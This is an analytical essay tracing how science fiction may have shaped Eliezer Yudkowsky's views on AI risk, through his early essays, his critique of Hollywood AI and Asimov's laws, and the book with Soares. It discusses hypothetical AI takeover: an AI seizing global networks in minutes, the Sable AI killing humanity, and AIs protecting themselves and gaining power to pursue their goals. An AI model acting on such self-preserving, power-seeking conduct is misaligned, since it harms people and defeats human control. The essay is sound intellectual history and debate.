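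The story may have contributed more. He says that because it was "just a story", he felt free to follow the idea wherever it led, and one of his readers agreed that fiction makes uncomfortable thoughts feel safe. But the story was his own, and its plot device wasn't an AI, so it didn't give him a picture of machines destroying people. Fiction also wasn't the only route to the idea. Another commenter, who had always thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms, didn't see "what the big deal is".

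None of his messages from 2002 or 2003 discussed here mentions the story, so the claim depends on his recollection alone. He had little reason to invent it, since he calls it "an embarrassing confession" and critics could use it against him. In 2008 he refused to show anyone the story because he hadn't finished it, so nobody else can check how much of the idea it contained.

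## How he used science fiction in his arguments and warned against it

Yudkowsky cited novels freely in his early essays, often while forecasting the real future. He also complained for years that films and novels had misled other people about AI, and in 2007 he wrote an essay calling it a fallacy to reason from them. Readers can use that essay's standard to judge his own use of fiction, from his essays of the 1990s to the book he published in 2025.

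### Sixteen ways to share a world with superintelligence

Fiction is most prominent in Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis*, a 1998 essay on life after the Singularity. It lists sixteen "Zone Barriers", reasons superintelligences might leave humanity alone or keep its world going. He rated each from "moderate probability" to "not plausible", and for ten of them he described the result by naming a work of fiction.

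| Barrier | What happens | His rating | Fiction named as the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Superintelligences leave for somewhere that suits them better | Moderate probability | Vinge, *Marooned in Realtime* |
| Mortal/Singularity Compact | They give their makers a tiny share of their computing capacity | Low probability | Greg Egan, *Permutation City* |
| The Archive | People are upgraded, and their old selves keep running as backups | Low probability | Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *Permutation City* combined |
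| Embrace of Tides | They drift towards neutron stars and black holes | Slightly plausible | David Brin, *Heaven's Reach* |
| Bottlenecks | Self-improvement stalls a little above the human level | Slightly plausible | John Barnes, *Mother of Storms* |
| Synchronization | Everybody is upgraded at the same pace | Very slightly plausible | Marc Stiegler, "The Gentle Seduction" |
| The Pause | The owners of nanotechnology suspend progress for a thousand years | Very slightly plausible | Walter Jon Williams, *Aristoi* |
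| Zones of Thought | Superhuman thought is possible only at the edge of the galaxy | Not plausible | *A Fire Upon the Deep* |
| Basic upper limit | No mind can be much more intelligent than ours | Not plausible | *Mother of Storms* |
| In silence and quiet | They stay nearby and choose not to interfere | Not plausible | *Mother of Storms* |

Yudkowsky's argument for the Compact owes nothing to *Permutation City*, a novel in which people live on as software in a simulated city. He used the title only to name where the humans would end up. He imagined superintelligences everywhere agreeing to give a quintillionth of their capacity to the race that created them. He supposed that one race in a quintillion can check how earlier superintelligences behaved before it builds its own. Such a race would presumably refuse to go ahead if they had broken the agreement, so the share given equals the chance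 that a race can check. This reasoning is thin, because he doesn't explain what a superintelligence gains by keeping the agreement once its makers can no longer stop it.

The entry on bottlenecks rests on a technical argument earlier in the essay, where Yudkowsky answers Max More's doubt that human-level AI would lead at once to something far more intelligent. Yudkowsky granted that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that any mind tends to get stuck at that level. He replied that people don't wire their own brains. Their genes supply a much simpler process that does the wiring, so the human level shows where that process stops, not where a program that redesigns itself would. If an AI did stall at the human level, he thought it would break through within ten years. He mentions *Mother of Storms* only after this argument, to illustrate a world where the stall lasts.

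*Aristoi* contributes more to the entry on the Pause. Yudkowsky calls the people who control nanotechnology "the Aristoi", the name of the novel's ruling class, so he had the book in mind while describing the scenario and not just when labelling it. He rated the scenario low because he doubted that programming nanomachines would be easy enough to give one group that much power. The novel probably explains why the scenario is on the list, but not the rating he gave it.

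Yudkowsky knew that writers include some things only to make a plot work. He called the zones an "ad-hoc method" of getting mortals and Powers into the same story. He made up a substance called "eganite" to rationalize them, but concluded that he couldn't see it happening outside science fiction. He also noted that Brin hadn't tried to explain why superintelligences should be fond of black holes. His list was meant both as speculation about the real world and as help for novelists. He introduced it as ways of having human and superhuman minds "in the same world/novel", and one entry includes a tip for writers who want to spoil the paradise it describes.

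His dislike of certain plots may have affected his ratings, however. He admitted that an upper limit on intelligence was "superficially plausible", since nobody had seen a mind above the human level, but dismissed it as an excuse for "not doing anything interesting with the so-called transhumans". He apologized to Barnes, whose book he otherwise liked. He also argued that people like him had thought of dozens of uses for extra computing power, and that a limit wouldn't explain why nobody has detected aliens. Neither argument shows that there is no limit. Whether a limit would make a novel dull has no bearing on whether one exists, and a reader bored by slightly superhuman characters may be too quick to expect far more intelligent beings. This is the clearest sign in the essay that his reading influenced an estimate, and it pushed him towards expecting very powerful machines rather than hostile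 ones.

### Counting the titles

In all of *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky names ten works of prose fiction: the eight titles in the table, John DeChancie's *Paradox Alley* and Egan's *Quarantine*. He refers to nine pieces of nonfiction, of which three are his own and six are contributions to an online colloquium on the Singularity. He names no textbook or research paper. These counts include each work once, with the Culture novels as one work, and leave out television, computer programs and books he alludes to only through a character.

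The essay depends less on fiction than the count suggests. Nine of the ten works appear in the list of barriers, which covers only futures where humans and superintelligences coexist. Because novelists need human characters, they have explored those futures thoroughly. When Yudkowsky discusses whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, he reasons from whether it needs atoms and whether it values people. He uses a novel only to label one of the pleasant outcomes, and gives no title for the outcome in which everyone dies.

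### Powers and shock levels

Yudkowsky also borrowed words from fiction. "Zone Barrier" comes from Vinge's zones, and "Transcend Point" evidently does too, since the Transcend is the zone where Powers live. But he gave "Transcend Point" his own definition. A self-improving AI that becomes more intelligent can make its code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. The Transcend Point is where each gain produces a further gain at least as large.

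Suppose each gain produces another half its size. A first gain of 1 is followed by ½, ¼ and so on, and the AI stalls as the total approaches 2. If each new gain is nine tenths the size of the last, the total approaches 10. If each is as large as the last, the gains never stop. This threshold would be the same under any name, but "Transcend" suggests that an AI that passes it will become a god. That doesn't follow, because the ratio could soon fall again. Yudkowsky did expect the AI to "go all the way", but he argued for this separately and called it "just a guess".

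He used "Powers" in the same way. In March 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that people had to consider whether "late-term Powers are sensitive to the initial conditions". He meant whether the way people build a superintelligence affects what it eventually does. That became the central question of his career, and it can be stated just as well without the word "Powers". By 2001 he was taking some of his main terms from computing instead, such as "Sysop" for the mind that would run the solar system. But *Creating Friendly AI* refers to an AI as "ve" instead of "he" or "it", a pronoun Egan had used in his novel *Diaspora*. The pronoun was useful to Yudkowsky because he was trying to stop his readers from thinking of AIs as people.

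The SL4 list was named after "shock levels", a term taken from Alvin Toffler's nonfiction bestseller *Future Shock* (1970). An early member of the list recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky thought most people couldn't think coherently about technology too many levels beyond what they already knew. In the reading list of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky recommended the novel *Diaspora* as a way to get used to strange ideas, not as information about superintelligence. He called it "chiefly useful for dissipating future shock" and noted that no superhuman minds appear in it.

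But calmness is a poor measure of understanding. In September 1998 Yudkowsky could calmly contemplate the death of everyone he loved, so he would have scored very high on his own scale. Someone horrified by the same prospect would have scored lower, although horror was arguably the better response. A community that admires people for not being shocked may find it hard to notice when it should be alarmed.

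### Hollywood's robots

At first, Yudkowsky objected to fiction largely because it could turn people against his project. In a section of *The Plan to Singularity* on dealing with opposition, he mentions reactions learned from *Star Trek* alongside deeply held moral principles. He also counted "no fad television programs about the Singularity" among the conditions for the safest path. But he wanted to recruit science-fiction fans, and he did not object to stories that had prepared people to support his project.

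In *Creating Friendly AI*, he explained why stories get AI wrong. Drama needs conflict, he wrote, and the most obvious conflict is between two human wills. Writers therefore imagine AIs as enemies who might revolt, allies who might betray us or comrades whose affection might fail. He traced all these plots to social instincts that humans evolved and an AI would lack. He was sure that an AI trying to exterminate humanity wouldn't make speeches about how humans, like the dinosaurs, had had their time, and wrote that "Only Evil Hollywood AIs do that".

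The book includes a comic list of film clichés. In one, a good AI turns evil and immediately acquires every negative human emotion. In another, an AI that feels nothing about thousands of deaths is sorry when it kills its creator, and its horror unfolds at human speed, though it should take microseconds or a century.

Yudkowsky thought two clichés were "actually fairly realistic". One was that a spaceship's computer would beat the crew at chess, a safe claim because a program had beaten the world champion four years earlier. The other was that a newborn AI could take over the entire global computer network in five minutes. He supported this with a parenthetical remark about how bad humans are at network security. Poor security might make a break-in easy, but it doesn't show that a new program could take over every network in five minutes. He was less critical of a film cliché when it agreed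 with his own expectation of a sudden takeoff.

He also objected to stories in which an AI carries out an order literally, with disastrous results. He compared them to older tales about wishes from a djinn and contracts with the Devil, in which the creature misunderstands on purpose. He thought such fears mostly came from imagining the AI as a person. Two years later, he warned Bill Hibbard about an AI that pursues smiling faces. That scenario ends much like the old tales, but the AI in it bears nobody any malice. Critics are right that his later examples resemble genie stories in plot, but he had already rejected the genie's motive.

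Yudkowsky considered some fictional AIs relevant to his work. His reading list for *Creating Friendly AI* has a heading for novels with relevant "plot elements", and the first entry is Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, "especially noteworthy for the first seven pages". In those pages, researchers wake the Power that destroys them. He had listed the novel by June 2001, at least a year before he came to expect such a disaster himself.

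### The campaign against Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are the best-known fictional answer to the problem of controlling AI. Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* lists them. The first forbids a robot to hurt people or, "through inaction", to let them be hurt. The second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", which takes priority over the others and extends the ban on harm to humanity as a whole.

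In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky objected that people who want Asimov Laws assume an AI naturally wants to dominate and that programmers must suppress this. He called this the "adversarial attitude". People with this attitude always wanted some feature to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", but he thought that if an AI stops wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost". He opposed regulating AI partly because he expected that Congress would adopt something like unbreakable Asimov Laws.

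In 2004 the Singularity Institute used the release of *I, Robot*, 20th Century Fox's film loosely based on Asimov's stories, to take the argument to the public. That May, its *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004) appealed for volunteers and proposed to continue Asimov's tradition of picking apart his Three Laws of Robotics. *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004) publicized the website the day before the film opened. Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, called the film "a wonderful chance to engage more people". The site was to have articles, weekly polls, a blog and a list of books. The announcement quotes Emerson and the advocacy director, Michael Anissimov, but not Yudkowsky, so it is better evidence of the institute's tactics than of Yudkowsky's.

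Asimov's plots, however, can neither support nor refute his laws. As Brookings points out, the laws are a plot device, and most of the stories are about robots that follow them and still go astray. But Asimov invented those failures, so judging the laws requires an argument that doesn't depend on his fiction.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, a reader argued that a robot following Asimov's First Law, which forbids allowing harm through inaction, would have to stop people from climbing rocks, eating ice cream and playing competitive sports. It would never let a woman risk pregnancy, and it would end by locking everybody in padded cells. With no children being born, that generation would be the last. Another commenter recognized this as the premise of a story called "With Folded Hands". The reader hadn't read that story, but later wondered whether the idea had come from the film *I,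 Robot*. The argument doesn't depend on either work, because it follows from the wording of the law. To define "harm" more sensibly, programmers would have to specify what people value, which is the hard part of the problem and which the laws leave out.

### The essay on fictional evidence

Yudkowsky first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, so he was warning people about stories around the time he began warning them about AI. He published the full argument on 16 October 2007 in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that when the subject of advanced AI came up, people responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time.

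Yudkowsky starts from the premise that storytellers and forecasters have different aims. He quotes Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning and nothing replaces it. Bostrom wrote that this might be much more likely than heroes repelling an invasion, but that it would be no fun to watch.

Yudkowsky next argues that correcting for such distortions isn't enough, because an author can't express uncertainty in a story. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. A real author has to choose one weapon, and makes many other choices like it. Readers then give the whole set of choices a short name like "*The Matrix*" and treat it as a single idea.

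He then argues that most of the evidence needed to form a belief goes into picking out a possibility worth considering. He calls the world of *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition", meaning that its odds start at one to one halved 100 times, or about one in a million trillion trillion. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so 98 bits bring them to one to four, and five more bring them to eight to one in favour, or about 89%. Someone who starts by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules is arguing about the last few bits without having the first 98.

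Yudkowsky's final premise is that stories distort a discussion even when nobody believes them. He didn't think people believed *Terminator* was true, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on the date it gives for nuclear war. But they responded to the idea of a very intelligent AI by asking whether that hadn't led to a nuclear war, as if the film were history from another planet. The film also led them to ask who would win a war against robots, rather than how many kinds of mind are possible or how much depends on the way people build the first AI. He concluded that people shouldn't start from stories when they discuss AI.

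Some of these premises are stronger than others. The point about locating a possibility is sound, but it applies to any scenario, not only fictional ones. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's own posts seldom contained probability distributions. That is true, but an essayist can write "I don't know" at any point, whereas a novelist has to decide what happens. The psychological premise relies partly on experiments in which glimpsing a word changed people's judgements, and researchers have since failed to reproduce many of the more striking results of that kind. Fiction can also make a danger seem less likely. Another commenter, who had lectured on self-copying machines that might wipe out civilizations, found that some listeners took the idea less seriously because it reminded them of science fiction.

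Yudkowsky admitted in the essay that he had made this mistake himself. In a discussion not long before, somebody had suggested that Vinge expected little gain in intelligence from linking brains to computers, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, who isn't especially powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realized that he was arguing from a character who doesn't exist. Vinge's decision to portray Tunç that way might be weak evidence of what Vinge expected, but he may also have done it for the plot.

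The 1998 list meets this standard fairly well in one respect. Yudkowsky rated each outcome and never argued that something would happen because it had happened in a book. His choice of outcomes meets it less well. He probably included one as specific as Brin's black holes only because a novelist had written about it, though he argued that it was slightly plausible because regions of space differ so much that superintelligences might prefer some to others. The list's length reduced the problem, since a reader comparing sixteen futures is less likely to fixate on one.

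A commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he still rated reading science fiction as a leading way to train for thinking about the future. In what appears to be his reply, he wrote that people who read none often end up "spontaneously reinventing really bad science fiction". They tend to imagine the present with jetpacks and silver jumpsuits, he wrote, because they haven't seen a hundred alternatives.

### The story of Sable

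Yudkowsky kept writing fiction after 2007. The *‘Sci-Fi’ directory* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website includes two of Yudkowsky's stories from 2009, "Three Worlds Collide" and a piece of fan fiction. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, also contains a good deal of fiction. Barnett and colleagues complain that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a story, and that one of the book's three parts is entirely fictional. In that part, a company called Galvanic develops an AI named Sable, which kills off humanity with an engineered form of cancer.

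Yudkowsky had been writing essays about superintelligence for more than a decade before his known fan fiction appeared, so the Spectator's *The end is nigh* gets the order wrong when it attributes all this to his "roots as a fan-fiction writer". It is right, though, that he likes to make his case through stories. In *Resources for Part II*, a page of the book's online supplement, he and Soares write that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that a longer book would have explored several. They admit that stories can be "compelling in ways that dry reason cannot", and they warn readers not to fixate on one narrative, because a story depends on many choices that each seem plausible in isolation. If twenty such choices each had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole story would have a 12% chance.

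These caveats address the premise about uncertainty but not the psychological one. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that a film can distort people's judgement even when they know it isn't a prediction, and readers who know that the Sable story isn't a prediction are in the same position. His essay also described any influence on belief that isn't evidence as harmful on average, and a story that persuades where dry reason can't would seem to be such an influence.

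He and Soares have a partial defence. In 2007 Yudkowsky objected chiefly to starting from a story, and the Sable chapters come in the middle of the book, after a part that argues for its conclusion. Many people also doubt that a computer program could kill everyone, and one workable route is enough to answer them, even if that exact route is unlikely. But he and Soares still have to show that each step is possible with facts about biology and computing, since the cancer in their story works because they decided that it would.

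The defence gives no reason to think extinction is likely, which is what the book's title asserts. Readers have to rely on the other chapters for that, and Barnett and colleagues find the arguments there vague. Even a fair reader may remember Sable better than the arguments. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours retold the story in a video about the book, and the references in its *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* include a section comparing the two versions of Sable.

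## Whether the record shows that fiction caused the concern

The science writer Adam Becker opens his 2025 book *More Everything Forever* with Yudkowsky's ideas. In Singularity Weblog's *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech’s Future Myths*, he says that "Silicon Valley has confused science fiction with science". In a favourable review of the book, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, the political scientist Farrell (2025) writes that thinkers such as Yudkowsky, Vinge and Kurzweil developed their ideas from "a mixture of analytic philosophy and science fiction". Farrell adds that Becker goes back further, to Asimov and other writers of the 1930s to 1960s.

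Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* linked Yudkowsky himself to fiction. Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, reports that Becker imagines a better world in which Yudkowsky just becomes "the mid-grade scifi author he clearly wants to be". The New Statesman (2025) preferred the Sable story to the argument around it and likened the book's superintelligence to Cthulhu, H. P. Lovecraft's indescribable monster. These remarks describe what Yudkowsky's writing resembles, but they don't show that fiction caused his concern, because he could have reached his conclusion by argument and told it as a horror story afterwards.

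### How fiction might have done it

The scholar and artist Grba (2025) suggests in *Insidious Imaginaries* that science fiction "sweetens" certain ideas for scientists and engineers, who then treat them as established and neglect the alternatives, whether or not the ideas are sound. Fiction could influence someone this way even if they never knowingly took a fact from a novel. Yudkowsky's early writings offer some support for this account. He decided what to do with his life while reading a novelist, and in 1998 he dismissed an upper limit on intelligence partly because it made for dull characters.

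West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) calls postwar science fiction, mostly as retold in films, television and comics, the main intellectual foundation of the movement. It traces one of the movement's ideas back at least to a story Arthur C. Clarke published in *Playboy* in January 1965. In stories of this type, a sufficiently complex system becomes superintelligent almost at once, and it also acquires vengefulness, a need to dominate and an overpowering survival instinct. The blogger attributes this to anthropomorphism and the needs of plot.

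Yudkowsky had rejected much of that idea by 2001, when he gave the same diagnosis of fictional robots in *Creating Friendly AI*. He did expect a capable AI to protect itself and gain power, but as a means to its goals, not from instinct. His seed AI becomes superintelligent because programmers design it to rewrite itself, not because a network has grown complicated. The real similarity between his view and Clarke's story is the speed, and Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion in the same year as the story.

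In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, the historian Jill Lepore explains the fear differently. She takes her explanation from the writer Ted Chiang, who observed that the machine that destroys everything to make paperclips behaves like a modern corporation. On this view, people who fear such machines are really describing the companies that build them. That may be true of some people, but it fits Yudkowsky poorly. In 2003 Bill Hibbard worried about corporate greed, while Yudkowsky argued that a company's AI wouldn't even pursue the company's profits.

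A reviewer at dw2blog (2025), who sympathizes with some of Becker's aims, makes a similar complaint that he attacks a position few people hold. The reviewer says the concerns about superintelligence that Becker argues against are "weak imitations" of the real ones. Yudkowsky's own answers predate these criticisms. He has argued since 2007 that nobody should reason from stories, and in 2008 he blamed himself for his youthful errors. We can't tell from either answer whether stories influenced him, since people can be influenced in ways they disapprove of.

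### The argument from timing

The best evidence against the critics is the order of events.

| Date | Fiction he knew | Danger he accepted | What he wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1996 | Vinge's *True Names* collection, which he had borrowed | Powers might kill people, but only if life had no meaning | Superintelligence as fast as possible |
| September 1998 | *A Fire Upon the Deep* as well | Everyone might die, with a chance anywhere from 0% to 90% | The same |
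| March 2000 | The same | A "significant chance" that AIs would wipe people out | Speed, with fallback instructions for the AI |
| June 2001 | He recommends the first seven pages of *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Disaster if programmers get the goals wrong | Speed, with a Friendly design |
| May 2003 | No new influence on record except his own unfinished story | Disaster by default, through accident | No attempt until somebody understands the problem |

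By September 1998, Yudkowsky knew Vinge's novel about a murderous Power and had written that humanity might die, but he still urged building superintelligence quickly. This suggests that stories about hostile superintelligence were not enough to make him afraid. His attitude changed only after he stopped relying on objective morality and found out how hard it was to specify a goal. Arc, though critical of his ideas, also says that the young Yudkowsky was at first "on the side of the machines".

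The same argument counts against his nonfiction reading. Drexler's book and Vinge's 1993 essay also warned about superhuman machines, and neither frightened him at the time. The dates show that warnings in fiction and nonfiction had little effect on him while he believed that a superintelligence would be good, so they don't show that he got his fear from nonfiction instead of novels.

A critic can reply that the influence was delayed. Imagine a man who is sure that a saint protects him when he flies, so he reads about plane crashes for years without alarm. Then he loses his faith, and the crashes begin to frighten him. His reading wasn't enough to cause the fear, but it may explain why the fear is so strong and what he pictures when he boards. Belief in objective morality could likewise have kept Yudkowsky from being alarmed by the fiction he read until he gave up that belief.

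This is a good objection, and one can test it a little. If Yudkowsky's belief in objective morality had only delayed the stories' influence, the fear should have come soon after he lost that belief. By September 2000 he was calling arbitrary goals "the default scenario", yet he stayed hopeful for about two more years while he worked on a design. Suppose someone starts with a probability of one half that novels were an important cause of the fear, and thinks a gap that long is twice as likely if they weren't. The probability then falls to one third. That is some evidence against delayed influence but far from a refutation, and a critic could fairly say that his belief faded gradually.

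Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* may have given Yudkowsky a picture of how an AI disaster would begin, but it didn't supply the reasoning that made him expect one. His 2004 warning about people who stumble on a self-improving program they don't understand closely resembles the start of the novel, which he had recommended three years earlier. But he expected such a program to kill people because its makers would fail to specify what they wanted, whereas Vinge's researchers wake an ancient Power that is already malevolent.

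### How far his own word counts

The argument from timing would be weak if it rested on what Yudkowsky said later, because by then he had a motive to play down fiction. He had publicly called reasoning from stories a fallacy, so it would be embarrassing to find that he had done it himself. As early as 2008, Amor Mundi's *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* quoted a reader who said "the latest gambit" among hard-core futurists was to dismiss all science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. The blogger took the reader to mean Yudkowsky, among others.

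But most of the argument rests on messages from 1998 to 2003. In 1998 Yudkowsky had no reason to hide the novels he had read, and he cited dozens of them. He was also arguing for haste, so he can't have been adjusting his views to fit his later reputation for predicting disaster. The suspicion applies better to his 2008 posts, but even there he volunteered that one of his own science-fiction stories had helped change his mind.

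Yudkowsky's own account is least useful on how vivid the danger seemed to him. His mailing-list messages can show what he argued, but not whether he kept imagining the first seven pages of Vinge's novel as he wrote. If those images made him somewhat more confident than his reasons warranted, he probably couldn't have noticed, and nobody else can find out now.

### Sudden and overwhelming, or bad

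Yudkowsky's fear combines two beliefs. One is that superintelligence will arrive suddenly and be far too powerful to resist, which he believed in 1996 and still believed in his 2025 book. The other is that such a superintelligence will be bad for people, which he denied in 1996 and asserted by 2003. Any explanation of his change of mind therefore has to explain why he adopted the second belief.

Part of the first belief changed too. In 1996 Yudkowsky thought nobody could know anything about a mind greater than ours. In December 2004, when a member of the SL4 list said that any such mind was beyond prediction, he replied that he had once said the same, when he regarded intelligence as "a sacred mystery". He now meant to start a Friendly AI only if he could predict something definite about its effects, however abstract. So he gave up the idea of an unknowable future, which he had taken from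 the novelist Vinge, while still believing in the runaway improvement that the statistician Good had described.

If fiction influenced Yudkowsky's judgement, it probably shaped his belief that superintelligence will be sudden and overwhelming. He met that belief in a collection of stories. In 2000 he admitted to having wanted a dramatic Singularity with himself as the hero, and in 2001 he accepted the film cliché of an AI that takes over the world's computers in five minutes. West Coast Stat Views says that members of the wider movement also want the change to be big and soon, and differ mainly on whether it will be wonderful or catastrophic. Yudkowsky has held both of those views while continuing to believe that the change will be big and soon.

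An error in that premise would greatly affect his estimate of the risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that he gives a sudden and overwhelming superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving, and a 90% chance of being bad if it does. The chance of disaster by that route is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. In the 1990s he might have put the chance of it being bad at 10%, which gives 9%. Now suppose that novels had raised his estimate of the chance of arrival from 30% to 90%. Without them, his later reasoning about goals would have led him to 27% instead of 81%. Fiction would have tripled his estimate of disaster without making him think that machines would be hostile.

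Any fault, however, would lie in holding the belief more firmly than the arguments for it allow, not in having met the idea in a novelist's book. The idea doesn't need a story. Good argues for it from a definition, and Vinge, in his 1993 essay, argues for it from trends in computing. According to Grba, the mathematician John von Neumann considered the idea of a runaway AI in the mid-1940s and eventually rejected it. If Grba is right, a mathematician could reach the idea and reject it before the magazines and films that critics blame had most of their influence.

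### Garfinkel's track record

Whether a reader should care where a belief came from depends on how they plan to use it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* holds that when a book says everyone will die, "the only question that matters" is whether it is correct. The software engineer Ian Duncan disagrees, arguing in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) that the history of Yudkowsky's community matters because its alumni now ask the public to trust them about AI. A month later, he titled a section of *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026) "A reference check is not an ad hominem". Both positions are reasonable. A reader who can follow an argument doesn't need to know where its author got it. But few readers can check whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 95%, and anyone who adopts Yudkowsky's estimate is relying on his judgement.

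Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined that judgement in 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. After seeing how strongly people reacted to "death with dignity", he argued that they shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who was clever and had thought about AI for a long time. He made no claim about science fiction. He based his argument on a series of Yudkowsky's forecasts that he considered dramatic and overconfident, and he said that he had cherry-picked them.

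Two of the forecasts had already failed. Yudkowsky had guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and in 2001 he expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Truthdig quotes the second forecast against him but omits the wider range and his caveats that the forecast was only a guess and depended heavily on funding.

Garfinkel's most relevant example is the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, because it was about how suddenly AI would advance. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team has a few deep insights and writes an AI that can reprogram itself, leading to an intelligence explosion. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data. When Hanson suggested that this scenario implied economic growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said that didn't sound right except at the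 very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before nanotechnology, and more after that. This is still a remarkable forecast, but Garfinkel's summary makes it sound more extreme than it was, though a footnote gives Yudkowsky's full answer.

Yudkowsky's reasons, as Garfinkel lists them, came from biology. A person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and the brain doesn't look very complicated compared with a computer's operating system. A small change in design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees, and evolution, a simple process, produced the human mind. Garfinkel thought these reasons were far too weak to support the conclusion. A mind might need only a short program and still require enormous amounts of computing to train, as AI systems since then have.

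Garfinkel's explanation for the team of geniuses in a basement is that in 2008 most people thought of building an AI as writing code, not as training a network on huge amounts of data. Yudkowsky could therefore have got the idea from the AI research of his day, which is a simpler explanation than E. E. Smith's fiction, though the idea does resemble it. The example shows that Yudkowsky was very confident and that his reasons were weak, but not that novels account for his confidence.

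Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He thought most people with cleaner records have them because they never made big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought people should correct for that and still give his general outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that being innovative and giving reliable probabilities are separate abilities. Another participant illustrated why the probabilities matter. Someone who thinks AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone will see almost no point in preventing a pandemic that could do the same, because prevention would make a difference in only one future out of 10,000, compared with half of them if the chance were 50%.

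Other commenters thought it unfair to use Yudkowsky's opinions from 1999, which he had long since disowned. One compared them to a high-school essay. Garfinkel replied in later reflections that few teenagers conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone and then spend years of their working lives trying to prevent it. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's confessions are about why he took so long to fear AI, not about forecasting too boldly. But someone who had worked at MIRI recalled that in the early 2010s Yudkowsky expected AI to take longer than many of his colleagues did. Garfinkel conceded that he had not given enough support for his main conclusion about deference.

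Yudkowsky had already written something like a reply. In an imaginary dialogue about forecasting, he mentions "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected superintelligence in 2020 and nanotechnological war before 2015. He says that almost nobody in that circle put probability distributions on forecasts then, and that it is unfair to expect a nineteen-year-old to have done so. This is only partly convincing, because although he may not have spread his forecasts over a range of years, he liked to use probabilities. In 1998 he gave 85% to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would shed its arbitrary goals.

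Of Yudkowsky's failed forecasts, the one about nanotechnology is the most useful for judging fiction's influence, because it shows that he was drawn to sudden and total outcomes before he feared AI. That attraction could have come from novels, from Drexler, or from his temperament, and the forecasts alone don't show which.

### One founder and a field

The history of Yudkowsky's beliefs matters more than an ordinary researcher's because of his influence on the field. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* calls him "inarguably the founder of the field" of AI safety and suggests that he is the reason, directly or indirectly, why most of its researchers entered it. If fiction gave him his starting assumptions, others may have adopted them without reading the fiction themselves. That is a good reason to examine those assumptions, particularly the one about suddenness.

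But people who followed Yudkowsky into the field didn't copy his conclusions. Asterisk also describes his institute as increasingly isolated and convinced that everyone else is deluded about how bad things are. Garfinkel, who takes the risk seriously enough to have studied its history, put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent. People also come to worry about AI in other ways. Grba, who is critical of the idea, describes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as extrapolating from programs that pursue fixed objectives, which are standard in his field.

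Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, reached the same conclusion as Yudkowsky with apparently much less science fiction, but he is hardly an independent case, since he runs an institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Asked about science fiction in *Interview with Nate Soares* (Raskin), he said he had read some as a child and that it was "not a big part of my personality". He also named Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* as one of his favourite books and recalled that Vinge had attended a meeting on AI alignment in 2015.

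Yudkowsky knew stories about murderous superintelligences and still wanted a superintelligence built, which is enough to show that such stories don't reliably make their readers afraid. His case can't show how often they do, because nobody can know what he would have believed without the library book. He also wasn't chosen at random, since he is famous and his teenage opinions happen to survive in an archive.

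To find out whether fiction caused concern across the field, one would have to compare many people, including those who aren't worried. If 70% of the researchers who expect disaster grew up on science fiction, that would mean little if 70% of their less worried colleagues did too. The share among the less worried may well be high. Grba says that several generations of scientists and engineers have taken ideas from Clarke, Asimov and Le Guin, and that some universities use such stories to teach AI. Lepore thinks the people building powerful AI read a great deal of science fiction and draw the wrong lessons from it. If so, the genre has encouraged people to build AI at least as much as it has frightened anyone, as it encouraged Yudkowsky in 1996.
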